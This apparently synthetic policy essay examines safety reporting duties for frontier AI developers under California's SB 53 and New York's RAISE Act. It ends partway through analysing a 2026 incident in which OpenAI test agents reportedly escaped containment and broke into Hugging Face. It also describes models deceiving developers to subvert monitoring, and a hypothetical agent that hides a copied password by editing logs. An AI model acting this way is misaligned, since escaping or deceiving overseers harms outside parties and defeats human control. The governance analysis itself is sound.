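# Designing mandatory safety reporting requirements for frontier AI developers

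## What a safety reporting requirement is and why governments impose one

A safety reporting requirement legally obliges a company to give a government body or the public specified information about the dangers of its work, either on a schedule or after a particular event. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have had such duties for decades. Since 2023, a few governments have extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by the amount of computation used to train a model, and sometimes by revenue as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) identifies only four jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

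All of these laws respond to the fact that developers know more about their models than regulators do. Before releasing a model, a developer's staff test, for example, whether it will help someone make a weapon or can break into a computer network. The regulator sees what the developer chooses to publish. Economists call this an information asymmetry. For AI, it helps to divide it into hidden facts, hidden conduct and hidden expertise, because a reporting duty addresses some of these better than others.

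Hidden facts are events and results that the company knows about but the regulator does not, such as a failed safety test or a model that deleted a customer's files. These are the easiest facts to obtain through a reporting requirement because the company already has them.

Hidden conduct is how carefully a developer worked, which outsiders can't see from its results alone. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave testers no useful help in planning a biological attack. That result depends on how many hours the testers spent, whether any were biologists, and whether they tried the model with its safeguards switched off. Two developers can report the same result after very different amounts of work.

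Hidden expertise is the knowledge of what a result means. A regulator might have the complete test log and still not know whether a 30% success rate on a set of hacking tasks is alarming. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that an agency needs some of this knowledge even to ask the right questions, and that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. An agency without it can demand everything "relevant" or "material", but the company then decides what is relevant, which restores the asymmetry between them.

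### Why companies do not simply volunteer the information

There is a respectable economic argument that safety reporting doesn't need a law. Suppose AI developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score and can prove it, and customers pay more for safety. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume each one has the average, 50. A developer with a score of 80 is then undervalued, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 50. Customers now assume that the remaining developers average 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. After the next round customers assume 12.5, and the process continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it leads firms to disclose voluntarily because customers take silence as a sign of a low score.

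Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom developed the argument between 1978 and 1981, but markets often do not behave as it predicts. The first theoretical issue Dranove and Jin (2010) discuss in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the theory and evidence, is why sellers do not disclose through unravelling.

One reason is that buyers misread silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experimental game in which senders could reveal private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders predicted receivers' actions correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions. In the example above, if half of all customers read silence as a score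 of 50 and the other half reason correctly, the firm that is indifferent between disclosure and silence has a score *t* with *t* = ½ × 50 + ½ × (*t*/2). This makes *t* about 33, so the worst third of firms profit by staying silent.

A game between experimental subjects is quite different from a bank's choice of AI supplier, and a large customer can employ people to ask difficult questions. But customers don't get repeated feedback when the danger is a rare disaster.

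Unravelling also assumes that every firm knows its own score. *Certification Design with Common Values*, a paper on quality labels, credits Dye (1985) with showing that disclosure stays partial if some sellers are uninformed, because bad firms can pass as uninformed. In the same example, if one developer in four has run no tests, those that have tested and scored below 33 do best to say nothing. A duty to disclose only the results a company already has therefore rewards companies for not testing, so it makes sense to pair a duty to report with a duty to test.

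Even sceptical customers would leave the largest gap open, because the person harmed is often not the customer. A software firm that buys access to a coding model wants working code. If a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital, the firm loses nothing, so it has no reason to pay extra for proof that this could not happen. Such harms to public safety are the subject of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, and lists mandatory disclosure, reports of accidents above a set severity, audits and site investigations among the tools that governments might need.

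### The voluntary record

AI companies have had a chance to disclose information voluntarily. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

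Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 64% on the commitment to public reporting and 34% on third-party reporting, which means offering bounties or prizes to outsiders who find flaws. Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting.

The individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published safety evaluations, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies volunteer the facts that help sales.

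These scores have limitations. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, and a company may have done the work without publishing it. This matters least for public reporting, because companies had promised to publish. The sample also includes firms such as Adobe and Palantir that are not at the frontier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, average about 81% on public reporting, so the companies that most concern a regulator were also more forthcoming. But nobody could check what they published, and the commitments included no mechanism for monitoring.

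The most direct evidence on whether a mandate would do better comes from outside AI. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful when they expected to have to report breaches. Mandates also have real drawbacks. Guha and colleagues point out that companies could otherwise spend the money on making their products safer, that an incomplete report can falsely reassure people, and that paperwork burdens small firms most. The burden on small firms matters less if a law covers only companies that already spend enormous sums on training. False reassurance is the more serious worry for frontier AI, and the risk depends largely on what kind of report the law requires and whether anyone verifies it.

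### Kinds of obligation

Reporting laws combine four different duties. Scheduled indicators are figures that a company calculates by a fixed definition and submits every quarter or year, so that outsiders can compare it with other companies or with its own past. A company files an event report after an incident that meets a reporting threshold, the legal condition that makes the incident reportable. California's SB 53, for example, requires these reports for what it calls critical safety incidents. Event reports can come in stages. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short notice soon after discovery, which the company amends as its investigation proceeds.

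Narrative documents describe in prose how a company manages risk. The main example in AI is the safety framework, in which a developer explains which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks can convey reasoning that numbers can't, but they are hard to compare and let the company choose what to emphasize. The remaining duty is to give inspectors access to the company's records, staff or models so that they can form their own view.

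Only access does much to uncover hidden conduct and hidden expertise, but it is the most expensive for both sides. American food labels show the risk of doing without it. The Food and Drug Administration stopped randomly sampling food products, as Guha and colleagues recount, and in 1994 government auditors concluded that the accuracy of some 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

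Reporting requirements also differ in who gets to read the report. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which goes to the public, from registration, which goes to the government. A developer can tell a government agency about an unpatched weakness that would be unsafe to publish. Public disclosure, however, means that people outside government can notice when an agency does nothing.

For event reports, Wei and Heim break the design into seven dimensions.

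| Dimension | Options | What turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Fines that serve accountability can frighten off the people whose reports would teach most |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | A regulator can act on a report; an agency with no power to punish wins trust more easily |
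| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Details of a security flaw can help attackers, while details of a safety hazard help others avoid it |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Waiting for harm discards most of the available evidence |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates generally cover severe harm, and voluntary channels can pick up the rest |
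| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | An employee who fears retaliation needs more protection than a company does |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A report that nobody investigates improves nothing |

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that covers only serious harm will miss most of the incidents people could learn from.

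Wei and Heim developed the framework from the literature on AI governance and on reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then classified selected reporting systems from those industries by the seven dimensions and looked for recurring practices. They found, for example, that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals require opposite choices.

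This method shows what established systems have in common, but not whether those features made anyone safer, because the researchers chose only industries that already had robust reporting and did not compare them with industries that lacked it. They also did not weigh costs against benefits. Designs can also transfer poorly between industries. American rail regulators modelled a confidential reporting scheme on aviation's much-praised one, but only 23 of the country's 800 railroad companies took part.

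### Indicators and how they go wrong

An indicator is a defined, repeatable measure that stands in for something harder to observe. For example, the number of days a developer takes to fix a known security flaw is an indicator of how seriously it takes security. A lagging indicator counts past outcomes, such as serious incidents last quarter. A leading indicator measures something that ought to affect future outcomes, such as the share of planned safety tests that a developer completed before release.

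Lagging indicators measure what people care about, but serious incidents are rare. A developer that has one every five years on average, at random, will report none in about 95% of quarters, and a developer twice as dangerous will report none in about 90%. A regulator could watch both for years without being able to tell which is more dangerous. Leading indicators produce data every quarter, but they are useful only if the thing measured reduces harm, and for AI the evidence for such links is still at an early stage.

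Every indicator is to some degree a measurable proxy for the real concern, and it can be a poor one. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, but they also noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A loose proxy does limited damage until somebody has a stake in it. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Guha and colleagues give an example from hiring software. American guidance treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Companies adopted the 80% figure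 as a test of fairness for their algorithms, and a common way to pass is to discard any data that correlate with group membership, which can include the best predictor of who will do the job well.

Gaming means deliberately improving the reported figure without improving, or while worsening, what it is meant to measure. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data because a thief cannot read it without the key. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key, according to the Kesari study that Wei and Heim cite. Where states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

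Vague wording also makes it easier for companies to withhold information. When American road-safety rules left unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers told investigators that the defects did not exist or had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults it had denied. Unclear definitions can lead to under-reporting even by organisations with little to hide. A 2020 presidential order told US federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Guha and colleagues report that Customs and Border Protection would not classify its face-scanning system as AI.

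A government that writes a reporting requirement for frontier developers therefore has five choices to make. It must decide what developers report, especially whether near misses and leading indicators count alongside actual harm. It must also decide how many indicators to ask for, since a company can easily game two or three and few officials will read fifty. The third choice is who helps to select and define those indicators, since the companies know the most but also have the strongest interest in the answer. The fourth is whether to fine companies only for failing to report, which encourages disclosure, or also for what their reports reveal, which discourages candour. The fifth is who checks the reports against evidence that the company does not control. English hospitals, American nuclear plants, aviation and environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat each offer evidence on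 at least one of these choices.

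## California and New York: what the state laws make developers report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to describe how they manage the gravest risks from their models, follow that description, and report certain incidents to the state. It is narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed but Newsom vetoed after the technology industry objected. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 1047 originally contained a section on third-party audits, which SB 53 leaves out.

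New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adopts most of California's definitions. The two laws differ in only a few provisions, but several of these cover situations where a company might otherwise delay or avoid a report.

### Which developers the California law covers

SB 53 sorts companies by computing power and by revenue. The enacted text, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA (2025) in *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months of continuous running to reach that threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that shape a raw model's behaviour, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting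 the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and takes on most of the law's duties.

Revenue is an odd test of danger, because a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little falls below the threshold, however capable its models are. It must publish some basic facts about each model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so SB 53 provides no fine for a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident. The legislature wanted to spare small companies "behind the frontier", and the exemption makes sense for them, but that reasoning doesn't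 cover small companies at the frontier. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of these developers, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them, but only the legislature can make the changes.

### What developers publish and what they file

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control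 of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

| What the developer reports | Who must report | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
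| Basic transparency report: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | All frontier developers | The public | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public, in the transparency report | At or before release | Yes, with redactions |
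| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | No |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | No, apart from anonymised state summaries from 2027 |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | No duty to publish |

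The framework matters most because a large developer must comply with it as well as publish it. It must cover ten subjects. The developer must explain how it uses outside standards, which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses third-party assessors, updates the framework, protects unreleased models against theft, responds to incidents, and uses internal governance to make staff follow the framework. Finally, it must address the risk from its own use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around human oversight.

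The transparency report is a more modest requirement, which a developer may satisfy with the system card, the technical description that companies already publish when they release a model. Much of this part of the law therefore makes an existing practice mandatory. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, finds the same pattern across the American states, where proposals that mirrored industry practice became law and more demanding ones did not.

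The filings on internal use go further than that practice, but the wording is weak. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this clause alone does not require it to make an assessment. The framework partly closes this gap, because the developer must describe how it assesses internal risks and then do what it described. The developer still decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them, so one that assesses little will have little to summarise, like the developers in the earlier example who had run no tests.

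Developers may also redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of and reason for each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions, but a prosecutor who later obtains the original can check whether the developer used a trade secret claim to hide an embarrassing test result.

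SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban deters developers from lying about a bad result much more than it deters them from leaving the result out of a summary.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer reports an incident only if it fits one of four descriptions in SB 53:

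- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, so a thief who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
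- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every incident on the list except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no incident to report under SB 53, even though the theft might be among the most serious security failures in the industry's history. The law's chapter on whistleblowers has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes property damage from stolen weights, but the definition in the reporting chapter leaves that out.

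The clause on deception is the law's only real provision for near misses, and it gives the developer a lot of discretion. Suppose a coding agent that a company uses internally edits a log to hide that it has copied a password. One engineer may see an attempt to defeat monitoring that a more capable model could repeat with terrible results, while another may see a clumsy attempt to finish a task, with no material increase in catastrophic risk. If the company takes the second view, it files nothing. If AI incidents resemble the hospital incidents that Wei and Heim cite, which rarely caused major harm, a definition built around death and injury will cover few of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which prompted proposals to amend the law.

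The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Developers file it through a confidential portal run by the Office of Emergency Services. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also invites reports from the public. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

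SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but does not define discovery. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to write their own definition. If an engineer noticed tampered logs on 1 March and the company's investigation confirmed the cause on 22 March, a company that treats confirmation as discovery would have until 6 April to report, five weeks after its staff first saw the evidence.

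### Employees as a source of information

Since the state sees only what developers send it, SB 53 protects some of the employees who could contradict them. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken this law, or punish the employee for doing so. The same protection covers warnings that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

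Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

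These protections are strong but cover a narrow group. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This plainly includes safety testers, but it may leave out an engineer on the training team who notices that nobody ran a promised test. California's general whistleblower law still applies to that engineer, but without this chapter's special channel and remedies. The statute also protects disclosures to officials and managers but not to journalists. This limits the damage from leaks of dangerous information, but if the state does nothing, the statute doesn't protect an employee who then goes to the press.

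The whistleblower provisions may be the most useful part of the law for a regulator worried about hidden conduct, because employees know how carefully the company tested. But the regulator can't control when employees come forward. They do so when they are alarmed enough to risk their careers, so the state will hear about flagrant breaches more reliably than about a slow decline in care.

### Trust but verify

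The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put such laws into practice, presents the approach as an answer to a dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that writes detailed rules now may entrench bad ones, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, the government therefore trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the accumulated evidence to write better rules later.

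Three of the report's contributors have since joined institutions it discusses: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic; Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, joined OpenAI; and Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't discredit their argument, but they reflect how few people know the subject well and how many of them work for the companies.

There is a good case for letting companies choose their methods while nobody knows which work best. One developer might have outside experts test for biological risks, while another runs automated tests every week. If a rule prescribed either method, regulators couldn't compare the two. But this flexibility also lets each company write the standard by which the state will judge it.

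Suppose developer A promises in its framework that three outside biologists will test every model before release, while developer B promises "appropriate expert input". A then releases a model that only two biologists have tested. B consults no outside experts on any of its models and considers this appropriate. A faces a penalty for violating its own framework, while B has probably violated nothing, although its testing is worse. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires only that developers explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company can satisfy the requirement on third-party assessment by explaining that it doesn't use third parties.

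How much this matters depends partly on the size of the fine, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of breaking a particular promise in a given year, and that the Attorney General would detect and prove half of such breaches. The expected fine is then at most 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000 a year. That is trivial even for a company that has only just passed $500 million in revenue, and a reputation for careful testing is probably worth more. Fear of a fine this small gives a company little reason either to weaken its framework or to comply with it.

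Raising the cap on penalties would give a company more reason to honor a promise in its framework, but also more reason to delete it. With a maximum of $30 million and the same probabilities, the promise would cost the company up to $3 million a year. A state can avoid this trade-off by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, because a company can't delete a promise that the law requires. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard of care for them.

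Having to publish changes to their frameworks places some restraint on developers. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so customers, journalists and its own staff can compare it with the old one. However, the justification doesn't have to convince anyone, and the deadline appears to allow a company to drop a commitment, release a model the following week, and publish the revised framework after the launch. The transparency report for that model must summarise the steps the developer took under its framework, so a careful reader who kept the old version might notice the change.

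### New York's version

New York's law began as a tougher bill and moved towards California's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, subject to agreed amendments. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the changes cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one $3 million, down from $30 million. The state also replaced its definition of a large developer, which was based on computing power, with California's revenue threshold.

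Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, regard the convergence of the two states' laws as more important than the remaining differences. This convergence lowers compliance costs because a company can write one framework for both states. New York's law also has the same gaps as California's, including the four definitions of a critical safety incident, which New York copied almost word for word.

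| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery, undefined | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who can vary the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer | The developer, with the office's agreement |
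| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the Act |
| First state summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

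The rule for when the reporting clock starts is a clear improvement. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting duty in the state's code, gives a developer 72 hours after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In the example of the tampered logs, if the evidence of 1 March already supports such a belief, the report is due on 4 March, even if the investigation is unfinished. A company can't postpone the deadline by defining "discovery" narrowly, though it can still argue about what it was reasonable to believe. Three days is too short to establish the cause of a complicated failure, but developers may amend the report later, which is roughly the staged approach that Wei and Heim recommend.

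New York's law also does more to keep the state informed about incidents if federal rules arrive. Both states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. California's law doesn't require the developer to send the state anything in that case, so its Office of Emergency Services might stop hearing about incidents altogether. New York's office would still be informed, because the developer must send it a copy of each federal report at the time of filing.

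The two statutes' framework requirements differ by a few words. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects. New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. On its own, this difference would have little effect beyond legal arguments over the wording. But *Section 1429* of the General Business Law, as reproduced by Public.Law (2026), lets New York's office adopt regulations to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, such as information after a critical safety incident. The office could specify what "in detail" means, for example that a framework must name the tests a developer uses and the results that would stop a release. Developer B's "appropriate expert input" would then no longer be enough. Requiring detail would still not ensure a good standard,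 because a company can describe a poor test precisely.

The office with this power, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is new. It made its first full-time appointment in September 2026, naming Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Staff at the Department of Financial Services with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Drawing on a university's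 expertise is sensible because the state can't easily outbid AI companies for staff.

New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its required share. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the reported information changes. After notice and a hearing, the state can penalize a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for giving false information, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state may also take enforcement action against a company that doesn't register, but a spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how that would work.

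### Who checks whether developers comply

In both states, the larger fines apply only if the Attorney General sues and wins. To show that a developer violated its framework, the state must learn what happened inside the company. SB 53 gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Attorney General the power to inspect a model, enter a laboratory or order an audit. To verify compliance, California must therefore rely mainly on whistleblowers, contradictions between published documents, and harm too visible to hide.

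Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers this kind of arrangement inadequate. Its proposal for federal law, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, calls for independent assurance, in which someone other than the developer checks the developer's safety practices. ARI argues that the government must provide this at first because no private market for it exists. Approved private firms could gradually take over, with the government keeping the authority to step in when they fail. ARI also argues that a federal law should displace state rules on frontier AI only if it meets these and other minimum conditions.

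The best defence of SB 53 is that a law with mandatory checks might not have passed, since Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader earlier bill. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess models. But an auditor checking compliance with a vague framework would only certify that a company had kept promises that mean very little, and a clean certificate might reassure the public more than it should. Audits and minimum standards therefore probably need to be introduced together. Broadband Breakfast reports that Wiener thinks audit provisions could return under California's next governor. Illinois has already added independent audits to its own version of the law, which takes effect at the start of 2027.

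Outsiders have little basis so far for judging how well California's approach works. In February 2026 Wiener himself thought it was too early to tell. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and the state doesn't have to summarise incidents until January 2027. Its summaries will then give only anonymised totals. If the total is two, readers won't know whether developers had two incidents or had forty and judged that thirty-eight of them didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. The summary would be far more informative if the state also checked a sample of the events that developers decided not to report, but SB 53 gives officials no right to see those.

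New York has made more visible preparations than California to enforce its law. On 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Her office will have lawyers assigned to the subject but, like California's, will need evidence from inside the companies.

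### Models that a company uses before release

Both laws require the main public report when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. A company that trains a new model in January, gives it to its own engineers in February and sells it in September does not have to publish a transparency report until September. During the seven months of internal use, the company's most capable model may write its code and help train the next model without the public knowing that it exists.

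This matters because several of the risks in SB 53 can arise before a model has any customers. A model can evade its developer's control, or attack another organisation's computers, from inside the developer's own data centre. A thief can steal its weights before launch. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might sharply accelerate its own progress. This would happen almost entirely in internal use. Timing also affects the quality of the report. If a developer completes its assessment just before an announced launch, the people who write the summary will know that a bad result threatens an expensive plan.

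Both states' laws cover models used only inside the company, but they require less detail about them than about released models. Incident reports cover internal models, frameworks must address them, and large developers file periodic summaries about them. For a released model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. For an internal model, it sends the government a summary of any assessment it has made, on a schedule that in California it can choose. Some secrecy is justified, since competitors would learn from a public report what was coming and thieves might learn what was worth stealing. But those dangers are smaller when the report goes only to the government, so the need for confidentiality supports giving the government a fuller report.

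A legislature could fix this without making information about unreleased models public. It could require each quarterly filing to identify the most capable model in internal use, when staff began using it, what access it has to the company's systems, and which tests the developer has run or postponed. The information would then be due every quarter, regardless of the launch date, and a developer that had not yet tested the model would have to say so in writing.

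## The 2026 agent incidents: what reporting thresholds missed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

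An agent is a model that can run programs, open web pages and work towards a goal for hours with little supervision. The breach is a good test of the reporting rules because SB 53 had been in force for six months, OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and its agents had plainly attacked an outside company. Yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to California.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
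|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| By 23 July | OpenAI has disclosed its role |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the breach |
| By 9 September | California has said that the breach fell below SB 53's threshold |
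| By 18 September | OpenAI has notified authorities in the EU |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack first. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then went public within about three days, since Rep. Ted Lieu's office had responded to the disclosure by 23 July in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, mentions the notice to EU authorities. GovAI also observes that the public learned of this and similar incidents from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

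### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That position can be checked by applying each of the four clauses in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the facts.

The clause on stolen or altered model weights applies only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The agents broke into another company's systems, with no reported injuries.

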